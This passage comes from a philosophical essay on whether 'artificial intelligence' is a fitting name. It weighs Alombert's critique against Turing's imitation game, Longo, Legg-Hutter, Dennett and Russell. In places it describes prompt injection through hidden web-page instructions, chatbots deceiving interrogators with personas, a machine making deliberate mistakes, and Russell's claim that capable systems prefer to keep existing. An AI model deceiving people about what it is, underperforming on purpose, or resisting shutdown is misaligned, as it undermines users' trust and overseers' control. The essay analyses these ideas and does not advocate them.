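Simondon also described an opposite mistake, which people who cite him against AI tend to omit. He wrote that our culture treats machines as mere assemblies of matter, with a use but no meaning. It also fears that they will rebel, so it talks of putting them at the service of humanity, as if enslaving them were a safe way to prevent revolt. Alombert avoids the first attitude when she studies chatbots as writing systems, but "it only calculates" comes close to it. Simondon is also awkward to cite in support of the word "automaton", because he thought automatism a rather low degree of technical perfection and preferred machines that leave some room to respond to outside information.

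Juan Luis Gastaldi, a historian and philosopher of science at ETH Zurich who spoke at her own colloquium, had a similar reservation. He complained in his abstract that people who denounce the effects of neural language models almost always reject the models as instruments of knowledge without really analyzing them. He proposed to ask under what conditions they could be such instruments.

The other half of this argument comes from a lecture Canguilhem gave to a movement for scientific responsibility. Near the beginning, he named IBM as an example of the powers that take an interest in how people think. Much of the rest is about phrenology, the nineteenth-century theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's mental faculties. Practitioners in the United States soon used it to select staff and advise on marriages. One popular book used a portrait of Descartes to attribute his "I think"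 to a faculty for perceiving what goes on inside us. Canguilhem remarked that this turned Descartes from an author responsible for his philosophy into the bearer of a brain.

This explains why the term "artificial intelligence" bothered him. Phrenology had removed the thinker from thought, and he believed that advertising was likewise removing the decision-maker from decisions. Alombert quotes the lecture and concludes that the term is a misnomer.

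That conclusion doesn't follow, because a word can be useful to salesmen and still be accurate. For example, Labourdette recounts in *Biological intelligence, electronic intelligence* how IBM chose a French word for "computer" in the spring of 1955, when it was about to start selling its machines in France. François Girard, the company's head of advertising there, thought the literal translation, *calculateur*, was too narrow. The company chose *ordinateur*, which suggests something that puts things in order. Girard rejected the critics' favorite description for commercial reasons, and the French don't seem to have formed false beliefs about computers as a result.

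The claim that such words hide people is stronger. Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »*, observes that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, produces a different kind of text from ChatGPT, and she attributes this to ideological biases that enter during training. Anyone who reports that "the AI thinks" something loses sight of the company that trained it.

But "automaton" would hide the company's role just as well. On Stiegler's reading, Greenspan disclaimed responsibility for the financial crisis by appealing to automation, not intelligence. A clerk who tells a customer that the refusal was automatic protects the manager at least as well as one who says that the AI refused. The decision-makers stay hidden until someone names them. "xAI trained Grok to answer like this" names the company, and it still would if "its AI" replaced "Grok".

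### What the name accomplishes

The subtitle of Leveau-Vallier's chapter in the ArTeC collection refers to the "symbolic efficacy" of the signifier "artificial intelligence". The phrase recalls a 1949 essay by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on how a shaman's song could help a woman through a difficult birth. Lévi-Strauss thought the song worked by giving her a story in which her pain had a place, whether or not the story was true. On this reading, what the name "AI" gets people to do matters more than whether it is accurate.

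Vitali-Rosati, in *De l'intelligence artificielle aux modèles de définition de l'intelligence*, points out that the expression "artificial intelligence" groups very different methods and tools, such as language models and expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists. The name can also encourage people to spend money. In July 2025 the French government launched a plan to spread AI among businesses under the slogan "Osez l'IA !" ("Dare to use AI!"), promising a 20 percent gain in productivity. Alombert compares the slogan to "Dare to know", which Kant gave as the motto of the Enlightenment. Her comparison is a little unfair to the officials, but the slogan is a good example of the name's appeal. If the government had urged managers to use revisable digital storage instead, they would have asked what it was for.

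A broad term like "AI" can mislead people when they apply a conclusion about one program to another. For example, a firm might buy a chatbot to forecast its stock levels because its managers have read that AI is good at forecasting. Breadth is not a fault in itself, since "medicine" covers both surgery and aspirin, and "automaton" would be even broader than "AI". A list of what the particular program has done would protect the firm better than a new name for the whole group.

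Leveau-Vallier seems more interested in learning from the quarrel over words than in winning it. For the 2024 colloquium, he proposed to analyze the dispute between people who credit language models with understanding and people who call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they repeat plausible strings of words at random. He expected this to clarify what the models are and do, and he called the arrival of "talking machines" a philosophical event. His position is more open than the announcement that the machines do not learn, which he also helped to organize.

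### Unpaid authors and displaced workers

The subtitle of *La face cachée de l'intelligence artificielle*, which means "what thinking machines prevent us from thinking", summarizes the practical argument. People have limited attention, and words such as "learning" direct it toward the machines and away from the people who wrote the data or who will lose their jobs.

The case of the data is more persuasive. When a company says its model "learned" from a novel, the word suggests a student who borrowed the book from a library and owes the author nothing. "Storage" suggests a copy, and authors usually ask to be paid for copies. The choice of word therefore favors one side of a real dispute, but it doesn't settle whether payment is owed, since schools pay for textbooks so that pupils can learn from them.

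Alombert's own remedy doesn't require new vocabulary either, since a parliament could pass it into law and still use the term "machine learning". In a book with the economist Gaël Giraud, she suggested that the large generative AI companies pay into a common fund. The money could support good content and collaborative platforms, because paying each author separately would be complicated.

Alombert's refusal to compare machines with people becomes a problem when she discusses displaced workers. A system will put people out of work only if it does their job well enough for the employer. Anyone who wants to protect those workers, such as a union negotiator, therefore has to compare what the machine achieves with what the workers achieve to find out which jobs are at risk.

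Her best evidence of harm is unrelated to the name. By *bêtise*, the stupidity in the title of her 2025 book, she means a collective loss of meaning. Her example in the 2026 conversation is a large machine learning conference that received a flood of papers, many of them AI-generated. The organizers had too few reviewers, so they used AI for reviews as well, and some researchers got back reviews that quoted sentences their papers didn't contain. The same thing would have happened if everyone had called the software a computational automaton, because text had become easy to produce but was still a lot of work to read.

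### An opponent of the word who uses it

Alombert still uses the term "AI". Her July 2025 article uses "digital automata" alongside "recommendation AI" and "generation AI", and its introduction ends by urging readers to dare to transform artificial intelligence. She often qualifies the term with quotation marks or "so-called" in writing, but mostly leaves it unqualified in conversation. She has worked with colleagues on a tool that transcribes online videos so researchers can search them by keyword, and she presents it as an example of what AI can do when a public institution designs it.

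Alombert can honestly use the term "AI", because she has to let her readers know what she is talking about, and a bad description can still be a good label. Physicists still say "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", even though they split atoms. But her usage shows that "AI" does refer to something, so "there is no artificial intelligence" can only mean that the description is wrong or that it does harm. Her usage also weakens the case for harm, because if she can use the word for years without forgetting the companies, the authors and the workers, other people presumably can too.

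Alombert grants in passing that agentic AI will transform a great deal, especially in work, production and daily life. The name "automated writing" doesn't explain why, because it applies equally to a model that drafts a refund policy and an agent that pays out refunds.

She also warns that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. An engineer explaining the fault would say that the agent mistook the attacker's text for the user's request, but the chair comparison should rule out words like "mistook". The engineer could say instead that the automaton performed a calculation on some tokens. That would be equally true when the agent ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked, so it wouldn't explain the fault.

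## What Turing's imitation game says, and how the critics read it

People who think machines can be intelligent usually believe that Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, agreed with them. They cite his 1950 paper for the view that a machine that converses as well as a person should count as thinking. Alombert reads the paper as a prediction of machines that deceive people. The text supports both readings, partly because Turing changed the rules of the imitation game as he went along.

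### A man, a woman and a machine

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. He wrote that if the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" decided the answer, one could find it with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed a game for three people instead.

An interrogator sits in one room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another, so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The interrogator has to work out which of them is the woman, and the man tries to mislead him or her. Asked about the length of his hair, the man might say that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

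Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before, so the machine only has to fool the interrogator as often as the man did, not every time. If men fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that managed 30 would do as well. But Turing didn't say whether the interrogator was still looking for a woman or was now looking for a human being.

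A page later he assumed that the machine should try to give answers that "would naturally be given by a man". Taken literally, this would be a poor strategy for posing as a woman, but writers in 1950 often used "man" to mean any human being. After several pages on how computers work, he restated the game with a man playing the woman's part. Later still he mentioned a version with only one witness, which examiners already use as the viva voce, or oral examination.

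| Place in the paper | Part A (misleads) | Part B (helps) | What the interrogator must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A man | A woman | Which one is the woman |
| Substitution, on the next page | A machine | Presumably still a woman | Turing doesn't say |
| Restatement, eight pages later | A computer | A man | Presumably which one is human |
| Oral examination | One witness, alone | Nobody | Whether the witness really understands |

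### What Turing predicted

Directly after the restatement, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This allowed for interrogators who still did much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Philippe Lemoine, talking with Alombert, recalled the prediction as a stronger bet that nobody would be able to tell the machine's answers from a person's, whatever the question.

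In the next sentence he called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He then predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. His dismissal of the question resembles Alombert's chair comparison, but nobody expects a similar change in usage to let us say that chairs sit. Turing also spent nearly half of the paper answering people who denied that machines could think, which suggests that he did not find their denial as meaningless as the question.

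One of them was Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man, and that people get around the difficulty with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner asking a sonnet writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

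### Machines that deceive

Alombert complains that people attribute to Turing many things he didn't say. In the conversation she published with colleagues, she argues that he thought the meaning of "thinking" would have to change before anyone could say that machines think, so he never claimed that they would think in the usual sense. She also points out that the computer imitates a man pretending to be a woman, not simply a human being, which makes the game an imitation of an imitation. She concludes that Turing predicted machines that could deceive rather than think.

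Some of the paper supports her. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it sums, since it would get them all right. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator. His own sample dialogue may contain an example. Bodon (2023), in *L'interaction humain-machine à la lumière de Turing et Wittgenstein*, points out that when the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and gives 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing didn't explain the error, so a reader can't tell whether the witness is a person who made a mistake or a machine that made one deliberately.

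Researchers who run the game today also see deception in it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on how language models persuade and deceive, recommends using the game to measure deceptive ability. The psychologist Cameron Jones, whose experiment is discussed below, told Neuroscience News that the game is "a game about lying for the models" (*Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*).

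But "an imitation of an imitation" adds a layer that the game doesn't need. In the opening version, a man imitates a woman. A machine that takes his part would also imitate a woman, not a man pretending to be one. It would have to match the man's score, but it wouldn't have to copy how he plays.

The restated game fits Alombert's reading even less well. In it, a man plays the witness who helps the interrogator, and he does best by telling the truth. The computer still misleads the interrogator about what it is, but it has to sound like someone who is answering honestly rather than pretending to be someone else.

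Turing's passage on the oral examination is the most awkward one for her. He wrote that examiners use it to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He offered it to Jefferson as a test that a sonnet-writing machine might pass. The passage would not have answered Jefferson if Turing had thought that good answers showed only a talent for deception.

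Turing also thought a machine could make human-looking errors without being programmed to fake them. Near the end of the paper he proposed building a simple "child-machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He said this training would produce human fallibility "without special 'coaching'", and told the reader to reconcile this with his earlier remarks about deliberate mistakes. (The printed sentence says fallibility would be "omitted", which is probably a slip, because he then explains that learned processes never give completely certain results.) Today's language models are closer to the child-machine than to the program that makes mistakes deliberately.

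Alombert is more convincing about the word "thinking", but only partly. Turing expected both usage and educated opinion to change, and he didn't separate the two. If only usage changed, machines would think in a new sense, as they have "memory" in a new sense, whereas a change of opinion would mean that people had come to believe something they used to deny. And since Turing had begun by refusing to let ordinary usage decide the matter, being told that machines don't think in the ordinary sense wouldn't have troubled him.

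She also suggests that Turing plays with his readers by giving them contradictory theses, like the paradox of the man who says that he is lying. The paper does contain some play, but Turing was fairly candid about his rhetoric. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief".

Even if Turing had predicted only that machines would deceive people, it wouldn't follow that those machines don't think. A shop-window dummy can briefly fool a passer-by, but it can't answer questions. A swindler who gets through five minutes of suspicious questions has to work out what his victim believes and which answers would give him away, and we call that thinking in a person. Alombert needs a reason not to call it thinking when a machine gives the same answers, and she takes one from Simondon.

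### The calculator and the sum

Simondon compared people and calculators in 1953, and *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024) reprints the passages for a course. He had in mind a machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal that counted in binary. He wrote that a person could count in binary only with extreme concentration, while a large machine would have needed many more parts to do decimal arithmetic.

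Suppose a person and a machine both have to add 13 and 6. The person adds 3 and 6 to get 9, copies down the 1, and has 19 after two columns with nothing to carry. The machine works in binary, where the numbers are 1101 and 0110. Working from the right, it gets 1, then 1, then 0 with 1 to carry, then 0 with 1 to carry, and then writes down the carried 1. The result is 10011, which is 16 + 2 + 1, or 19. Almost no step in one procedure corresponds to a step in the other.

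The example proves Alombert's point that equal results don't show equal processes, but it doesn't prove that the calculator isn't adding. Everyone would say that it is, because "adding" names an achievement, and anything that reliably gets the sum has added. Other words, such as "handwritten", name a process. A printed letter isn't handwritten, even if it contains the same words as a handwritten one.

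"Thinking" seems to belong to both groups. "She thought about it for an hour" describes a process in her, and it can be true even if she reached no conclusion. "He thought of a way to fix the roof" credits him with a result. People who define intelligence functionally extend the second use to machines, while Alombert relies on the first. The calculator example doesn't settle which of them is right, because everyone already treats "calculating" as the name of an achievement. Simondon himself described the relation between human and machine as an equivalence of functions carried out by different operations, and a functionalist could accept that description.

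Turing had considered a similar objection in reverse. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to imitate a man, yet do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that we can set it aside if some machine plays the game well. He therefore treated success as good evidence of thinking, but didn't treat failure as evidence against it. Alombert and Simondon question whether success is good evidence. Turing's main argument that it is, which he made in reply to Jefferson, is that we have no better basis for judging that other people think.

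In the 1953 texts, Simondon also distinguished the robot from the automaton, a distinction that might serve Alombert better than the calculator. A robot exists to imitate a human being, so it needs an audience for its illusion. His examples of robots run from the first Greek statues to the statue of Memnon, which made sounds when the morning sun struck it. An automaton exists to carry out a task without a person directing it, often by methods no person would use, and it needs no audience. By this division, a language model is an automaton when it checks a proof and a robot when it persuades a stranger that it is a student in California. Alombert's preferred word, "automaton", is therefore wrong for the behavior that worries her most.

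Another reason Simondon refused to treat machines as the equals of people was that people can change their goals during their lives, whereas a machine only adjusts itself to a goal that someone has fixed in advance. He concluded that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. Five minutes of conversation could hardly test this claim about goals.

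### Running it again

Giuseppe Longo's more technical objection starts from Turing's definition of a discrete-state machine, which jumps from one definite state to another. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. Anyone who knows the positions of the wheel and the lever can predict the wheel's next position exactly. Digital computers are also discrete-state machines, with vastly more states.

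Much of the physical world doesn't behave like this. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimeter, Turing wrote, could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He also said that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error about one nerve impulse may matter a great deal. But he thought an interrogator who saw only typed answers couldn't exploit the difference. His example was a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. If the interrogator asks for the value of π, the computer can't predict exactly what the analyser would print. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 percent, and its answers will look right. A language model makes the same kind of weighted random choice for every token.

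In *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, a 2002 lecture in Rome, Longo offers the interrogator a way to win: asking both systems to start again from the same initial conditions and comparing the second run with the first. He imagines a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, and a computer that simulates it. Both start on the values 3 and 7. The computer uses exactly those numbers each time, rounds them in the same way and traces the same path. A real pendulum can only be released somewhere in a small interval around those values, so after a while its second swing departs from the first.

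A formula that Longo also uses makes it possible to follow this with numbers. It turns each value into the next:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Starting from 0.3, the next value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.84. A computer that starts from 0.3 twice gets the same series both times. The last column below shows the series when the second start is off by one ten-thousandth, representing an error too small for the available instruments to detect.

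| Step | Start at 0.3000 | Repeat at 0.3000 | Repeat at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 | 0.0860 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 |

The programmer can respond as Turing did with π, by adding random numbers so that the computer's second run differs too. Longo replies that the programmer is then imitating the pendulum rather than modelling it. By modelling he means programming the laws that are supposed to govern a system, whereas imitation only has to produce output that an observer can't distinguish from the system's own. He concedes that a clever mixture of the two might sometimes beat the observer. He then turns to turbulent fluids, where he expects random disturbances to break up whirlpools in ways that no real river would. He presents this last claim as a thesis based on experience with numerical methods,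 and doesn't prove it.

The distinction is sound and Turing would have accepted it, as Longo himself says. But an interrogator can't make the winning move in a conversation. He can't return a human witness to her state of five minutes ago, and she will remember a repeated question. A chatbot also keeps the earlier exchange in its text and draws its tokens at random, so it will usually phrase its second answer differently. Only the operator can clear the text, fix the random draws and run it again, and by then everyone knows which witness is the machine.

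Repeatability also has no clear connection to thinking. If a surgeon could restore a chess player's brain to exactly its state at noon, and the player then found the same move again for the same reasons, few people would conclude that she hadn't thought either time. Longo deliberately avoided the philosophy of mind and showed only that a computer is not a physical model of a brain.

Longo and Lassègue (2020) argue in *Actualité de Turing* that the 1950 paper contains two contradictory theses, that a discrete model like a computer can describe the mind and that it can't. They compare it with Turing's 1952 paper on how chemical reactions might produce biological forms. There he wrote equations that observation could prove wrong, whereas in the game the machine only has to fool an interrogator. Lassègue, a philosopher, had earlier argued in *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game* that the 1950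 paper is unfinished work on the notion of form rather than a founding charter for artificial intelligence.

Longo's own distinction removes the contradiction. Turing denied that the brain is a discrete-state machine but said that such a machine could imitate what a person types, and both claims can be true.

Longo and Lassègue also argue that the game puts its reader in an impossible position, because the reader has to identify with an interrogator who can't tell the players apart while knowing which is which. They infer that the game reveals something undecidable that it can't express. But readers of detective stories are often in this position, for instance when they know who the murderer is and follow an inspector who doesn't. Longo and Lassègue are more persuasive when they point out that Turing was a gay man in a country that prosecuted him two years later. A game in which people question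 a hidden man about his sex may well have meant more to him than it does to engineers. That would help explain why he chose it, but it is little evidence about whether the game tests thinking.

### Knowing how to go on

Alombert, Simondon and Longo all tell us to look inside the machine, but Bodon, who reads Turing alongside the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, advises nearly the opposite. On this reading, both men used "thinking" to mean an activity of operating with signs, not a private process behind the words. Understanding is being able to use a word suitably in varied situations, or knowing how to continue a series. A teacher can find out whether a pupil has understood 2, 4, 6, 8 by asking for the next few numbers, without inspecting the pupil's brain.

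This reading explains the oral examination better than Alombert's does, because the examiner is checking whether the witness can go on. But Bodon says that we can call a computer's handling of symbols its way of thinking only if we stretch the word, and he cites Wittgenstein's remark that we say only of human beings, and of what resembles them, that they think. He grants the machine a part in a shared social practice, but not consciousness or moral responsibility.

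Bodon's weakest argument is about poetry. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Bodon takes the witness to be a machine and argues that no algorithm could determine what it should write, since a poem draws on imagination and feeling that nobody can calculate. Yet any current chatbot will write the sonnet in a few seconds. Readers may dislike the result, but a calculating machine can produce poems even though there is no set procedure for writing them.

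### The experiment

Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, reported a version of the experiment with language models. Their study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* calls it the first rigorous test of such models by Turing's method. They used the three-party game without the question about sex, so their test most closely resembles Turing's restated version.

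The experiment had 284 participants, some of them undergraduates and the rest people paid to take part online. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts to test how well AI judges do, describes the procedure. Participants played eight rounds each and were randomly assigned to be interrogators or witnesses. The interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side on a split screen, then decided which was the person.

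Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some rounds, the instructions also described a persona, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words back into questions.

| Program | Persona | Interrogator chose the program | Interrogator was right |
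|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Yes | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human almost three times as often as they picked the actual human. Without it, they were right about both newer models nearly two-thirds of the time, which is still under Turing's limit of 70 percent. His prediction came true about 25 years late, and he badly underestimated the storage. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits he predicted.

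According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their age, frequency of chatbot use or self-reported knowledge of language models. Machines have done worse in speech tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the most successful system human 37.8 percent of the time in English, against 86.7 percent for human speakers. Turing excluded voices from his game, so this result doesn't count against his prediction, but it matters to anyone worried about telephone fraud.

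Alombert can fairly claim the result as support, since the experimenters draw the same lesson from it. Jones told Neuroscience News that people should be much less confident of recognizing a human stranger online, and Bergen warned about bots that talk people into giving up their social security numbers. The effect of the persona also supports her. GPT-4.5 can't have become twice as intelligent between rounds, since its parameters were the same, yet it went from 36 to 73 percent because someone described a character for it to play.

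ELIZA's score shows even more clearly that the pass rate measures resemblance to a person. Interrogators took ELIZA for a person slightly more often than they did GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write working code and explain a theorem and ELIZA can do neither. This counts against using the pass rate as a scale of intelligence. But it doesn't support the claim that none of these programs thinks, because a test that can't rank GPT-4o above ELIZA is no better at showing that they are alike.

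Turing's forecast about how people would use words has held up less well than his forecast about the game. Many people now say that a chatbot is thinking, but they should still expect to be contradicted by critics such as Alombert. Turing's oral examination would have been a better test of what the programs can do than casual chat. An examiner who asked ELIZA and GPT-4o why a poet would prefer a summer's day to a winter's would have known within a minute which of them could keep answering follow-up questions.

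## The case for keeping the word "intelligence"

People can defend the word "intelligence" without relying on the imitation game. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, called it a one-sided test. He thought that a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might know too little about people to pass. Humans can fail the test too. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter mention a judge who mistook a person for a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that leaves out imitation and depends only on what a system can achieve.

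### The ability to achieve goals

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This excludes advantages such as strength, money or height, which can help a person achieve goals without making them more intelligent. He attributed intelligence in this sense to people, many animals and some machines. On this definition, saying that a machine "only calculates" doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, because intelligence consists of some kinds of calculation.

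McCarthy made modest claims for the definition. He admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computations count as intelligent, and he did not think that whether a machine is intelligent was a sensible yes-or-no question. Intelligence involves many mechanisms, he said, and programs that have some of them are "somewhat intelligent". He also said that programs have no IQ, because children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other things, while even the most limited computer can repeat digits.

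Some successes impressed McCarthy less than others because he cared how a program got its results. The chess programs of his day played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions, which he regarded as using computation in place of understanding. He compared the chess contests to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that most describe an individual who pursues some kind of success in surroundings he or she can't fully predict. They condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stiegler's definition, the accomplishment of a goal or an aim, is similar, but Legg and Hutter also expressed theirs as a formula.

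### The formula and a small example

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, a machine and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the machine responds with an action. The rule by which it chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far is its policy, written π. The intelligence of a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

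Here μ is one environment, such as a game together with its payoffs. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

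The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They give the example of the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, and Legg and Hutter want a policy of choosing the simpler rule to do better on average.

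Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the left of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button alternates. The third is chess. One policy is a chess program that wins every game but presses buttons at random. The other is a simple learner that records which recent moves were rewarded and never wins at chess. The complexities and rewards are invented.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
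|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Paying button alternates | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.203 | 0.325 |

The chess program gets 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 = 0.2031, and the learner gets 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.325, so the learner is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the same way. They point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had rebuilt much of it.

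Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. Legg and Hutter accept this. They offer Υ as a definition and name practical tests that approximate it as the next major task for their research.

### Understanding that makes no difference

Alombert's main objection to language models is that they produce text without interpreting it. Legg and Hutter answered a similar objection from the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that he returns good Chinese answers to questions passed into his room. Searle concluded that a computer could also answer well without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter replied that if understanding affects performance, their measure Υ already partly captures it, and if it doesn't, they have no practical need of it. They added that this doesn't prove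 understanding doesn't exist.

But the reply works only for people who share Legg and Hutter's purpose of building powerful machines. A widow who receives a letter of condolence may want to know whether the sender meant it, and it won't satisfy her to hear that a letter written without feeling would have had the same words.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to describe machines in mental terms without first deciding whether they have minds. Someone playing a chess computer could try to predict its moves by tracing the electric currents in its circuits, but this is hopeless in practice. A player who knew the program could work out what its designers built it to do next. Or the player could assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance.

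Dennett's method, as quoted in the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, is to treat an object as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those desires in the light of its beliefs. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls any system whose behaviour people can predict this way an intentional system, "whatever its innards". According to a passage quoted in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), some computers undeniably qualify, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts.

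An engineer might say that an agent has stopped checking the database because it believes the fault is elsewhere. On Dennett's account, she is predicting what the agent will do, and its next few steps may prove her wrong. This answers the chair comparison better than arguing about the meaning of "intelligent", since nobody can predict anything about a chair by supposing that it is sitting.

Dennett considered the objection that the stance is too easy to adopt, since we could say that even a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is in the best possible place and wants to remain there. He answered that the lectern doesn't qualify, because we could predict its behaviour just as well without giving it any beliefs.

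Dennett's stance can even correct anthropomorphism, because it doesn't justify describing a program as a friend if that description leads to bad predictions. Bodon recounts that some people who confided in ELIZA became emotionally dependent on it, and that "I understand" was a stock reply for moments when the program had not understood. A user who believed that reply and expected useful advice would have been disappointed. The stance doesn't settle how capable a system is or which systems are agents, questions for which researchers have since devised formal tests.

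### Competence is enough to be dangerous

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives a functional definition of intelligence in *If We Succeed* (2022). The better a machine is at choosing actions likely to bring about what it aims for, the more intelligent he considers it. He traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply the objective and the machine finds the means.

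This is close to Stiegler's view that machines can analyze but lack reason, which sets ends. Russell thinks this division of labour is dangerous because people can't completely and correctly specify what they want, so a highly competent machine will pursue an objective that leaves out something they care about. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third wish is always to undo the first two.

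A hospital scheduling system told to reduce the average wait for an operation could do so by turning away the patients whose operations are hardest to schedule. It could do this without resenting patients or knowing what a patient is in the sense Alombert requires. Stuart Russell, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, says that his main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He adds that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing, whatever its objective.

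Russell is right that a machine's inner life makes no difference to this danger. But his argument would work just as well with "competence" in place of "intelligence", so it supports the functional idea more than the name. In the McKinsey interview *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, he also calls a related name, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "a little bit of a marketing term", though one that came from academics.

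The best reason to prefer "intelligence" here is probably that it implies breadth. "Competent" usually means competent at a particular job, such as plumbing, while Russell worries about systems that could quickly learn jobs nobody had prepared them for. However, "general competence" would also convey that breadth.

### Hui, Hayles and Floridi

Some philosophers who share much of Alombert's background also doubt that "it only calculates" is a good description. Yuk Hui, who wrote his doctorate under Stiegler, argues in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) and a later essay on ChatGPT that many critics of AI picture a seventeenth-century machine. In a clock, each wheel turns the next, and the movement of the hands doesn't change how the wheels are cut. A recursive machine, by contrast, feeds its results back into its own operation. For example, when a network trains, the error in one prediction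 changes the parameters used to make the next.

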